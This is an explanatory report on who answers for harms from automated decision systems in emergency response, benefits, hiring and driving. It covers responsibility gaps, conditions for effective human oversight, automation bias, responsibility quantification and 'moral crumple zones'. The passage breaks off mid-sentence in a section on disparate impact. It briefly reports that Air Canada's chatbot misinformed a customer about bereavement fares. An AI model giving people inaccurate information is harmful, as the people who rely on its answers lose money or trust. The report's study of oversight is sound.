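# Who answers for automated decisions in hiring, emergency response and driving

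## What accountability means and how automation breaks it

Automated decision systems are computer programs that make or recommend decisions that people once made on their own. Employers use them to sort job applications, emergency services use them to rank calls and plan evacuations, and car makers and taxi companies use them to drive. People usually stay involved to approve or correct a result, or to take over. When such a system does harm, accountability concerns who has to explain the decision, who may judge the explanation, and who has to put the damage right. Scholars have studied the role of computers in this problem since the 1990s, and an earlier form of it in large bureaucracies since about 1980.

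In a hypothetical case, a woman calls the emergency number because her father has begun to slur his words. Software transcribes the call and gives it a low priority, the call-taker accepts the rating, and the ambulance takes forty minutes to arrive. The father has had a stroke and never recovers his speech. The company that built the software says that its product only makes recommendations and that its contract leaves every decision to the call-taker. The fire department says it bought a tested product and followed the manual. The call-taker says she had a few seconds to decide, saw no reasons for the rating, and had to justify in writing any departure from it. All three accounts may be true, which makes it hard to say who should answer for the delay.

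Four roles recur in such cases. The vendor is the company that builds and supplies the system. The deployer is the organisation that uses it on people, here the fire department. The overseer is the person whose job is to watch, approve or correct the system's decisions, and the affected person is the one subject to them. One company can hold two roles at once, as when a driverless taxi operator writes its own driving software.

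### Accountability, blame and liability

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning whoever can call the actor to account, such as a court, an auditor, a parliament, a professional tribunal or sometimes a journalist. This definition is narrow enough to test, whereas in political speech "accountable" often means little more than "well run". The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The possibility of consequences is enough, and the forum need not have the power to punish. Ombudsmen in many countries cannot fine anyone, yet they often secure redress.

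The definition excludes transparency and control, which people often mistake for accountability. An organisation can be transparent by publishing information that no particular body ever examines. Control includes orders, incentives and rules that steer conduct in advance, while an actor gives account after the fact. A city that publishes the error rates of its call software and writes rules for its use has done something useful, but it has not yet accounted for what happened to the man with the stroke.

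Suppose his daughter tries to make it do so. She can complain to the city, and the city council can question the fire chief. But the chief cannot explain the rating, because the people who could explain it work for the vendor. The council has no authority over them, and if the vendor owes anyone an explanation, it owes it to the department under the contract.

Moral responsibility, unlike accountability, concerns whether blame is fair. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) adopts the philosopher Joel Feinberg's analysis, under which a person deserves blame for a harm if she caused it and her action was faulty. Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm or remedy it, and the law can place that duty on someone who did nothing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people frequently conflate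 responsibility with liability. In practice, accountability, moral responsibility and liability often exist without one another. A company that settles a claim on confidential terms pays without explaining. An engineer may deserve blame for a careless choice that no court or inspector ever asks her about. Cooper and colleagues also note that a forum may call on an actor for its money, ability to explain or senior position, even if that actor did not directly cause the harm.

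An accountability gap exists when no person or organisation has to explain, repair or pay for a harm, or when the wrong one has to.

### Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias gave the philosophical debate its name in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from a principle about control, that we can justly hold a person responsible for an action only if she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives in light of them.

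Under this principle, the operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for the results unless the machine departs from its manufacturer's specification, in which case the manufacturer is responsible. The operating manual defines the boundary, because an operator who knows from it what to expect can control the machine. In Matthias's example, someone who burns down his house with a candle that works properly is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

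Some accidents already fall outside this rule. For example, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars, using radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias holds that nobody is responsible and that society as a whole bears the cost.

Matthias then supposes that the vehicle steers itself and learns. It stores images of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how hard each stretch was, and picks its route by comparing new ground with old. If it now falls into a hole, the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the fatal choice rested on experience the machine gathered after it landed. Matthias makes the same point with a lift that keeps adapting to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making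 him miss an expensive meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach an optimum in the long run, but no one can use that proof to predict what the lift will do on a particular afternoon. These machines also learn partly by making errors, so the maker has to permit errors.

Matthias argues that a human supervisor cannot restore control, because people use such machines where the machine has better information than they do, where it works too fast for them, or where no expert is at hand. His example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without a senior pathologist. Nobody would need the program if an expert were always there to check it. He also argues that society will not give these systems up, because simpler programs cannot do the work. He concludes that there is a growing class of harms over which nobody had enough control to be responsible.

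Matthias's conclusion is stronger than his argument supports. He treats moral and legal responsibility together, although a legislature can make an actor liable regardless of how much control it had. In a footnote he allows that the lift's maker might answer for selling such lifts without proper warning. This concession is larger than it looks, because people still decide to sell, buy and switch on a machine even where nobody decides its individual movements. His argument also depends on machines that keep learning in use, but vendors train many systems and freeze them before shipping. A vendor that has kept the right records could in principle run the stroke call through the same version again.

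### Four gaps

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps and conclude that Matthias described only one of several problems. They argue that systems that don't learn can create gaps, as well as learning machines.

The culpability gap, which Matthias identified, arises when something wrong happens and everyone who contributed has a legitimate excuse. One example is a crash of a partly automated car. The driver, the car maker, a software firm, a second firm whose learning component uses data from other drivers, and the agencies that set the standards all contributed, but none could reasonably have predicted or prevented the crash. The gap causes practical as well as moral problems, since people who expect to have an excuse have less reason to take care, and victims are less likely to receive compensation.

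Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use "moral accountability" to mean the expectation that people can give one another reasons for what they do, a more everyday idea than the relationship Bovens describes. A doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic program, and so cannot tell her patient why she reached the diagnosis, has lost some of her ability to give reasons, even if the diagnosis is right.

Public accountability is the relationship Bovens describes, applied to public bodies. When an agency automates its decisions, discretion moves from case workers whom citizens can meet to programmers and data analysts whom they cannot, and who often work for private firms. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give an example from Virginia Eubanks's 2018 book on the automation of welfare benefits in some US states, where contractors could not or would not disclose why their systems had made mistakes.

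The gap in active responsibility arises before any harm occurs, when people do not see their duty to prevent harm or are unable or unwilling to meet it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine a manager at a technology company who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that limiting their harmful effects is not her job.

The stroke call could involve all four gaps. The call-taker cannot give the daughter the reasons for the rating, and the fire chief cannot give them to the council. Perhaps nobody at the vendor asked how the transcription would handle slurred speech, a symptom of stroke. There may also be a gap in culpability, but that depends on facts the daughter does not have, such as whether an engineer reported the weakness and a manager ignored it. The gaps also need different remedies, since software that displayed its reasons would help the call-taker but do very little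 about a vendor that never thought to test for strokes.

### Many hands and Nissenbaum's barriers

Much of this is older than machine learning. The political scientist Dennis Thompson wrote in 1980 about the "problem of many hands" among public officials. So many people contribute to a large organisation's actions that an outsider can hardly tell who should answer for them. Bovens describes decisions that pass through a series of offices and committees, whose members often leave before anyone can see how badly a rule works.

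Bovens lists four ways in which a forum can respond. It can hold the organisation to account. It can start with the official at the top and let superiors question the people below them. It can pick any member to answer for the whole, which Bovens thinks suits only small collegial bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each individual by his or her own contribution, which he considers morally far more adequate, though it requires the facts that outsiders struggle to get. Courts often hold the organisation to account because they then don't have to find the guilty employee. This works less well for automated decisions, because there are now at least two organisations, joined by a contract, and each can blame the other.

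The chain extends beyond the vendor. Cooper and colleagues describe how developers build on ready-made models and toolkits from other companies, and how a fault can enter when someone defines the task, chooses the data or selects the best of many trained versions. Coeckelbergh's *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (2019) adds a problem of "many things" to that of many hands. Cooper and colleagues still consider tracing such faults a technical challenge that people can meet. This matters for the law because a vendor that could have kept the records needed to locate a fault is answerable for not keeping them.

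Many hands is the first of four barriers to accountability that Helen Nissenbaum, a co-author of that paper, described in a 1996 essay on computerised societies. The second is the habit of treating "bugs" as a natural hazard of software. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, because any statistical method produces some errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program that detects skin cancer with an expected accuracy of 94 per cent. Its developers can describe any single wrong diagnosis as one of the six errors expected in every hundred. If accuracy drops after release, they can call the decline a bug even if their own negligence caused it.

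Nissenbaum's third barrier is the use of the computer as a scapegoat. She compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which played a causal part but intended nothing. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) recounts a case in which Air Canada tried a version of this. After its chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, the airline argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. In 2024 the tribunal rejected the argument and awarded the customer C$812. Medsker and Virmani attribute the result to favourable conditions that rarely occur together: a discrete harm, an identifiable victim, a single line of causation and a competent tribunal.

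The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim full ownership of their products but disclaim responsibility for the results, typically through terms of service that customers accept with a click.

### The case against a new gap

Some philosophers deny that the kind of gap Matthias described exists. Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, distinguishes these sceptics from writers who accept that gaps exist but see no great cause for concern. Tigard, a sceptic, argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020) against both the pessimists who want to halt the technology and the optimists who want to bridge the gap, because both assume that technology has created one.

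Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue in *The risks of autonomous machines* that these machines do not create a gap in blame. Such a gap would require a harm for which blame is appropriate but cannot be attributed to anyone. In their view, some harms are blameless, so no blame is missing. Where blame is appropriate, it falls indirectly on designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators. They see the real problem as whether people build these machines to a morally acceptable level of risk.

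According to Champagne's *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, Peter Königs accepts that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but denies that we need to see them as a problem. Champagne argues that this position is self-defeating, because a responsibility gap that bothers no one makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one. This argument is about the meaning of words, so it cannot establish how much harm a gap does. Danaher (2022) goes further than Königs in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, arguing that some gaps are welcome.

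Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that society can accept some failures of AI, just as it accepts that bridges sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions. In return, they said, makers must reduce the overall risk and the risk to each person, and push the rate of failure as low as is technically feasible. Discussing this argument, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in culpability are tolerable, but object that the comparison assumes an agreed standard of reasonable care. Engineers have such a standard for bridges, whereas lawyers are still arguing over what reasonable care means for a system whose behaviour emerges from training and whose control several companies share.

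The reply is strong against Simpson and Müller and weaker against Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, who can say that an unsettled standard of care is a task for regulators and leaves no blame unassigned. But even if they are right and an engineer at the vendor may well deserve blame, the daughter in the stroke case still has no body before which the engineer must explain anything. An accountability gap can therefore exist without a gap in moral responsibility. Of the two, laws and contracts can more directly widen or close the accountability gap.

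### Approving and monitoring

Medsker and Virmani propose dividing duties by role. Developers, who set a system's objectives and initial permissions, should restrict what it can do and document its limitations honestly. Deployers should arrange effective supervision. Day-to-day operators mainly need protection from liability for failures they could not have prevented. The proposal is a recommendation without legal force, and it covers AI agents that act on their own inside computer systems.

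How much an overseer can answer for depends first on the form of the oversight. Some overseers approve each decision, which engineers call having a human "in the loop". The call-taker is one, since the software's rating takes effect only when she accepts it. Others are "on the loop", like a person at the wheel of a car that steers itself. They only monitor, and the machine carries on unless they intervene. An approval is an act that leaves a trace, and a court or an investigator can ask for the reasons behind it. A monitor's fault is a failure to act, so an investigator has to establish what the person could have noticed and how long he had to react.

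Medsker and Virmani doubt that approval is usually the safer arrangement, although it looks safer. An approver needs to know why the system proposes an action, what data it used and whether anyone can undo the result. She also needs time to consider this and a power to refuse that the system enforces. Medsker and Virmani think most organisations give her only a checkbox, which then serves the organisation as a legal defence. Monitoring has the problem Matthias describes, that machines may know more or act faster than their supervisors.

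Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, sees both problems in emergency services that work with drone swarms, where operators become supervisors and commanders become validators. He writes that they may keep formal responsibility while losing the practical conditions for interrupting or disagreeing with the system, and blame tends to fall on whoever was nearest, a position that the anthropologist Madeleine Elish named the "moral crumple zone". A job title reveals little about how much control someone has. A call-taker who has four seconds for each rating and must justify every refusal in writing is only monitoring the system, even if the formal role is to approve its ratings.

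## What a human overseer can and cannot be held responsible for

The call-taker's responsibility for the rating she accepted depends on whether she had enough time, enough information and enough power to refuse it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) offer a way to judge this in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they ask what a person needs to do that.

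### Four conditions for effective oversight

The first condition is causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while a member of a university admissions committee may only need the freedom to disregard the software's ranking. A stop button that does not work is a "pseudo-option", and so is the chance to object in an organisation that ignores its overseers' objections by default. The second condition is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each intervention would achieve. The third is self-control, the ability to choose a course of action and carry it out, so the overseer has to be alert and able to concentrate. The fourth is fitting intentions. An admissions officer who overturns the high rankings of applicants of colour has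 power, knowledge and self-control, but he uses them to create the risk he should prevent.

Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, and that a responsible person with fitting intentions is an effective overseer. This resembles Matthias's principle that responsibility requires knowledge and free choice. For employers, it means that an organisation that gives someone an oversight job without the means to do it is poorly protected and cannot fairly blame that person. Responsibility can also be shared. If the fire department knew that four seconds was too short and could have allowed more, it is responsible for the delay whatever the call-taker did.

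Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is enough, because the answer differs from job to job. An investigator would therefore need a standard for each job before applying the conditions to a particular person.

Time pressure mainly limits what an overseer can know, since she cannot look anything up in a few seconds. In extreme cases it also removes her power to intervene, because the chance to overrule the system passes before she can press the button. Having to act fast does not by itself excuse an overseer. Sterz and colleagues say that a worker acts with self-control even when he hits the stop button by reflex, milliseconds before a robot injures a colleague. The worker can see the danger at a glance, whereas nothing on the call-taker's screen shows that a priority rating is wrong.

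Opacity also limits an overseer's knowledge. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected evidence that having the system display its reasons often fails to fix this. In several experiments, explanations did not help people use a program's predictions well, and some explanations led them to trust wrong predictions more. In another, people who could see how a model worked were worse at detecting its mistakes.

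An overseer's self-control suffers when errors are rare. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person watching over a fleet of driverless vehicles in which almost nothing ever happens. A normal person's mind wanders in that job, and it is even rational to do other work while a system performs reliably. If nothing bad follows for some time, the habit can become what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness", and the overseer may stop intending to check at all.

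The fire department in the stroke case added a further obstacle by making the call-taker justify each departure from the software in writing. Sterz and colleagues observe that having to explain themselves can make people more attentive. But if an overseer must explain herself only when she overrules the system, and she cannot easily put her doubts into words, she has a reason to accept the rating.

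### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists distinguish errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which the person follows wrong advice. A call-taker who hears slurred speech and still accepts the system's low priority rating makes an error of commission. Green's review found the bias in experts as well as lay people, and it persisted after training and after instructions to verify the machine's output. He cites a study of live facial recognition in London in which police officers judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they were. *Check the box!* discusses one possible cause in the context of personnel selection, which is that people feel less responsible for a task when they share it with a machine,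 as they do when they share it with co-workers.

People also err by rejecting a machine's advice. Judges in several parts of the United States often detained defendants before trial when software recommended releasing them. They often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Overseers seem to struggle to know when to depart from the machine, and simply telling them to be more sceptical would not solve this.

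*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI systems working together did significantly worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combinations lost performance in tasks that required a decision and where the AI was better than the person. They gained in tasks that required people to create something and where the AI was not better. Wilson and colleagues infer that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes, but the comparison does not establish this. If a model improves faster than the combination, the combination can fall further behind the model while still improving on its own earlier results. The finding does suggest that a person who corrects a more accurate machine will often make its decisions worse.

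In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) examined how an overseer's sense of responsibility changes when software limits her choices. They recruited 280 people online to monitor a simulated delivery drone in ten 40-second videos, and analysed the answers of 274. In every video the drone met a critical situation, such as bad weather, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. An AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one, depending on the participant's group. The right action was available in every video except the last, in which every action led to a crash so that all participants would experience a failure.

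Participants with a single option felt less responsible for a crash than the others did, and felt that they knew less and had contributed less to the outcome. The experiment detected no difference in felt responsibility between people with two, four and six options. Only the single-option group made more accurate decisions, which the design almost guaranteed because the one action left to them was the right one. Participants rarely rejected every action. The paper's counts of these rejections vary between 44 and 50 out of roughly 2,800 decisions.

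The participants were not trained overseers and no real drone was at risk, so the experiment cannot show how professionals would behave. It does show that safe decisions and a sense of responsibility can conflict, because the arrangement that produced the safest decisions also left people feeling that the result was not theirs. People with two options still felt responsible, but decided no better than people with six. Faas and colleagues warn against placing a decoy beside the recommended action to make people feel responsible.

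### A reviewer with 200 recommendations an hour

In an invented example, a benefits office uses software that recommends whether to grant or refuse each claim. A reviewer checks 200 recommendations an hour, which gives her 18 seconds for each. The software errs in 5 per cent of cases, so ten of the 200 are wrong. She catches two of them and approves the other eight, which adds up to 64 wrong decisions over an eight-hour day.

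She reduces the error rate from 5 per cent to 4 only if she never overturns a correct recommendation. If she wrongly overturns two of the 190 correct ones each hour, she creates as many errors as she removes. Better software makes her position harder. If it errs only once in 200 cases and her habits stay the same, she catches one error every five hours and wrongly overturns ten correct recommendations in that time.

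Under the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out, a reviewer who checks 200 claims an hour can be held responsible for missing errors that a careful person would notice in 18 seconds, and for approving claims without opening them. She can hardly be held responsible for the other errors she misses. An investigator could find out which errors those are by giving the same claims to other careful reviewers at the same pace. If they also miss eight errors in ten, whoever set the pace has to explain why.

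### Measuring the overseer's share

Two engineers at Tel Aviv University have tried to put a number on an overseer's influence. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure causal responsibility, by which they mean the share of a system's output that comes from the person alone, averaged over many cases. For a system that gives a yes-or-no recommendation and leaves the final choice to a person, their formula is:

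Responsibility = H(X | Y) / H(X)

X is the person's choice and Y is the machine's recommendation. H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. For a set of possible outcomes with probabilities p, it is the sum of −p log₂ p, so a choice that is equally likely to be yes or no has an entropy of 1, and a choice that is certain has an entropy of 0. H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains about the person's choice once we know the recommendation. Her responsibility is 0 if she always follows the machine, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if her choices are unrelated to its recommendations.

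In the benefits office, suppose that the software recommends granting half the claims, and that the reviewer corrects one mistaken grant and one mistaken refusal. We can then predict her decision from the recommendation 99 times in 100. Her decisions have 1 bit of uncertainty in total, and about 0.08 remains once we know the recommendation, so her share is about 8 per cent. If she also wrongly overturns one grant and one refusal, her share rises to about 14 per cent, although the office now makes as many mistakes as it would without her. A reviewer who tossed a coin would have a share of 100 per cent. The model measures how much influence a reviewer has, not whether that influence does any good. Because it averages over many cases, it also cannot show who caused a particular harm.

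Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets and has a human operator who takes part in the decision to fire. They assumed that the operator and the machine use different, unrelated features of each object and the same value for each kind of mistake. They also assumed that the operator is perfectly rational, knows how accurate the machine is and has unlimited time to decide, and that behaviour does not change over time. Under these favourable assumptions, the operator's share of responsibility falls below 20 per cent once the machine is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from other objects, and it is close to zero when the machine is three times as good. When the two are equally good, her share is 40 to 60 per cent if both are accurate and 60 to 80 per cent if both are poor.

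The model gives the same result whether the operator must approve each shot or only has the chance to stop it, because it doesn't account for time. A slow operator can delay the machine if it needs their approval to fire, but has no effect on it if they are only monitoring.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested whether people behave as the model predicts by asking 60 students to act as quality inspectors in a simulated factory. Each student judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was intact or defective, with help from a system that showed a red or green light. Half the students had an easy version of the task, which made them accurate, and half had a hard one. Everyone judged 100 items with an accurate system and 100 with a less accurate one. Douer and Meyer then calculated each student's share of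 the decisions from the student's behavior.

| Student | System | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

Less accurate students with an accurate system departed most from the model. They overestimated their own ability and took on almost four times the share that would have been best, and they would have decided better by obeying the light. This is the opposite of automation bias. The setting may partly explain it, since the screen told students after every item whether they had been right, which few real overseers ever learn.

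In a second experiment, 30 students did the hard task with an accurate system that came in two versions. One version used the threshold that suited the students' own pay-offs. The other raised far more false alarms, as a factory might prefer if its main concern was defective goods. The students' share of the decisions was 43 per cent with the first version and 85 per cent with the second, compared with the model's predictions of 12 and 73 per cent. A system designed around someone else's priorities therefore leaves more of the work to the overseer, even if it is technically better than she is.

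In both experiments, students' ratings of their own responsibility rose with their measured share. But the strongest influence on those ratings was how good they thought the system was, ahead of their actual contribution. People who have heard that a system is excellent might therefore feel little responsibility for it even before they use it.

### The moral crumple zone

An overseer with little influence over an automated decision can still receive most of the blame. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the nearest human operator in a complex automated system may absorb the blame and so protect the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

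One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Two workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control room had no direct indicator of an essential water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which remained full. Believing there was too much water, they switched off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. A presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Newspapers emphasized human error. Elish also points to the managers, who had known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe and had directed workers to cut corners when testing valves.

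In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot switched off, leaving the crew to fly the aircraft, and a junior pilot pulled the nose up until it stalled. When the angle of attack became extreme, the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the warning started again. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators listed the feedback from the aircraft's systems and the crew's training among the causes, but American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. Airbus had recognised the icing problem and begun to replace the sensors on that model, though not yet on this aircraft.

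Elish traces part of the pattern to regulation. A United States rule makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft, and regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover itself goes wrong, the certified equipment has not malfunctioned, so only the pilot can have failed.

Elish argues that these operators were blamed out of proportion to their control, not that they were blameless. In both cases their actions made matters worse, and she accepts that the pilots had enough information to react. The cases show how this happens but not how often. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Technicians had no sign of the malfunction, and by the time the accidents became public, nearly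 two years later, inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that crumple zones tend to form right after a highly publicised accident, and she expects them to appear with self-driving cars.

Experiments suggest that people consider an operator's control when assigning blame if they are told how much control the operator had. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 participants read one of three versions of a legal decision that a person made with an AI system. On a seven-point scale, they rated the person's responsibility at 5.56 when the AI was little involved, 4.44 when it was moderately involved and 3.87 when it was heavily involved. Each version stated how much authority the person had, which early news reports of an accident seldom do.

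Appointing a supervisor can also draw blame away from others. In *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants judged the supervisor more responsible, and more deserving of punishment, when the AI system was supervised than when it was fully autonomous. They held everyone else connected with the system more responsible when it was autonomous. Even a person with no real chance to intervene may be blamed, as the title of *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* indicates.

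### Oversight as a shield for organisations

This shift of blame gives vendors and deployers a reason to appoint an overseer even if the overseer prevents little harm. Green argues that governments have built the same incentive into their rules. He surveyed 41 documents on government algorithms, including 23 passed or proposed laws. Some restrict only "solely" automated decisions, so an agency can escape the letter of the restriction by having an official rubber-stamp the result. Others require that officials be free to depart from the algorithm's recommendation. The most demanding require "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Green concludes that the evidence does not support relying on any of these forms of oversight, and that requiring oversight makes officials and the public feel safe about systems they would otherwise question.

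Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016 allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. The court worried about errors and bias, so it required a list of warnings with each score and relied on the judge's discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score is useless if it must never change the sentence, and that if it does change the sentence, it brings in the errors that worried the court. He thinks the court should have examined the program's quality instead.

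Green adds that agencies can claim credit for an algorithm's accuracy when things go well and point to the human check when they do not. The Austrian employment service, for example, praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that guided its help for job seekers. When critics raised the algorithm's limitations, the service called it only a "second opinion" that staff had to review.

Wilson and colleagues call this use of language "humanwashing", by analogy with the greenwashing of polluting products. They object in particular to the phrase "human in the loop". In engineering, the loop was a circuit in which sensors sent information to a controller, which sent instructions back to the machine. In everyday speech, keeping someone in the loop only means keeping them informed. A company can therefore use the phrase for a person who sees the results and changes none of them, while its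 customers imagine that the person controls the system. Wilson and colleagues advise readers to ask what effect the human has on the decision and what evidence there is for that effect.

Green's evidence is limited because much of it comes from laboratory studies and American criminal courts, and all of it dates from 2021 or earlier. He also reports an exception, in which staff who screened cases for a child-protection agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. So oversight can work, but an organisation that has not tested it has no good reason to expect it to. The objection about blame does not depend on this evidence. Even an effective overseer does not choose the software or set the workload, and a rule that focuses on her leaves those choices unexamined.

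### When a person in the decision helps

Green does not want to remove people from decisions. A person can consider circumstances the system was not programmed to record, and she can be asked for her reasons. Sterz and colleagues likewise cite studies in which operators caught errors by automated systems. The case for an overseer is strongest when she knows something the machine does not, or is better at choosing what to do. Douer and Meyer reach this conclusion from their model, and it fits the finding that combining a person with AI improves results where the AI is no better than the person. The call-taker is in this position if she can hear slurred speech that the software's transcript leaves out, but the benefits reviewer is not if she sees only the file the software has already processed.

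An overseer who has her own information also needs a job that lets her use it. Sterz and colleagues suggest that she could form her own view before she sees the recommendation, so that it does not steer her attention. This seems to work in part, though people tend to like such systems less. Training can show her the system's mistakes, which she would otherwise see too rarely to recognise. The deployer should also avoid giving her conflicting tasks, such as requiring a recruitment manager to fill posts with the best-ranked candidates and also check the ranking for unfairness. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into job design, adds that overseers are more likely to want to do the work well if they find it motivating and satisfying.

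These are proposals, and a deployer has to find out whether they work in its own office. Under the institutional oversight that Green proposes, an agency would have to justify in writing its decision to use an algorithm, including evidence that the planned human oversight is effective. It could not start using the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. A deployer could gather some of that evidence by putting known errors in the overseer's queue and counting how many she finds.

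The benefits office might learn from such a test that its reviewer needs far fewer files. If the software passed her only the 20 claims an hour it was least certain about, she would have three minutes for each instead of 18 seconds. The office could then fairly hold her responsible for most of what she approved. The other 180 claims would go through without any human check, and the office could no longer blame her for errors in them.

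## How hiring software rejects applicants before a person looks

Employers already let software decide which job applications a person reads. The software passes on the applications it scores highest, and the rest usually go no further. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 report that found more than 90 per cent of employers in the United States use algorithms to rank or screen applicants. One reason is the number of applications. In 2025, 360,000 people applied for 2,600 internships at the bank Goldman Sachs, according to Money Talks News' *It's a 'Paradox'*.

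### One application from upload to rejection

A hypothetical retailer advertises for a warehouse manager, and 1,000 people apply. One applicant has nine years of experience and lists her earlier jobs in a side column of her CV.

The retailer's software first parses the applicant's CV, extracting employers, dates and skills into a database. The vendor wrote the rules for this step. The parser skips the side column, so her database entry shows four years of experience. The system keeps both her file and the extracted fields, and anyone who compared them would see the mistake, but nobody has a reason to.

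The applicant then answers knock-out questions, which end an application if the answer is wrong. The retailer sets these questions. It asks whether she may work in the country and whether she can work nights, and she passes. This step leaves the clearest record because the system stores the question, her answer and the rule.

The software then scores the applicant against the job, using rules that the vendor and the employer both help set. Some systems count matching keywords. Pymetrics, the vendor that Bommasani and colleagues studied, had applicants play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks. For each client, it trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 of the client's current employees from those of random people in its database. The employer influenced the model mainly by choosing those employees. The resulting record contains the applicant's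 game results and a score between 0 and 1, but no reason for the score.

An investigator can learn more from software that always gives the same input the same score. Pymetrics's models did, so Bommasani and colleagues could have the vendor rescore 1,000 past applicants, although only 939 produced results because the vendor's infrastructure had changed. But Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, a test of two recruitment platforms published in July 2026, found that the same algorithm scored identical CVs differently on different attempts. When scores vary like this, the stored score may be the only evidence of what happened.

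A cut-off turns the score into a decision. Pymetrics recommended a threshold of 0.5, and on average 41.8 per cent of applications fell below it. Some clients preferred to see results as three colours or five tiers. The retailer has kept its vendor's threshold of 0.5, and the woman scores 0.47. She might have passed if the database had shown all nine years. The questions and the cut-off together remove 832 people, including her.

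Vendors often describe automated screening as advice. HireVue, whose software conducts and assesses interviews, says a human recruiter always makes the final decision. That may be accurate where there are few applicants, and Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which recruiters still shortlisted people from the bottom half of a ranking 18 to 31 per cent of the time. But the average pymetrics position drew 2,404 applications, too many for anyone to read, so Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection.

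The recruiter sees the other 168 files, in order of score, and decides whom to invite. She may have no fixed rule, and the system records whom she picked but not why. The software sends the woman an email, from a template the retailer wrote, saying that the retailer has chosen to proceed with other candidates. The email mentions neither the four years nor the 0.47, so she has no way to point out the missing column, and she does not know whether a person read her application.

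### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

Software can also disadvantage a whole group even when it reads every CV correctly. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral practice screens out a protected group at a markedly higher rate than others. In the United States, the concept is part of employment discrimination law under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and regulators call the measured gap "adverse impact".

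Suppose 400 of the retailer's applicants belong to group A and 600 to group B. The software passes 48 people from group A, or 12 per cent, and 120 from group B, or 20 per cent. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.6. Under the "four-fifths rule", a ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact.

The gap should also be larger than chance would easily produce. Bommasani and colleagues use a standard test:

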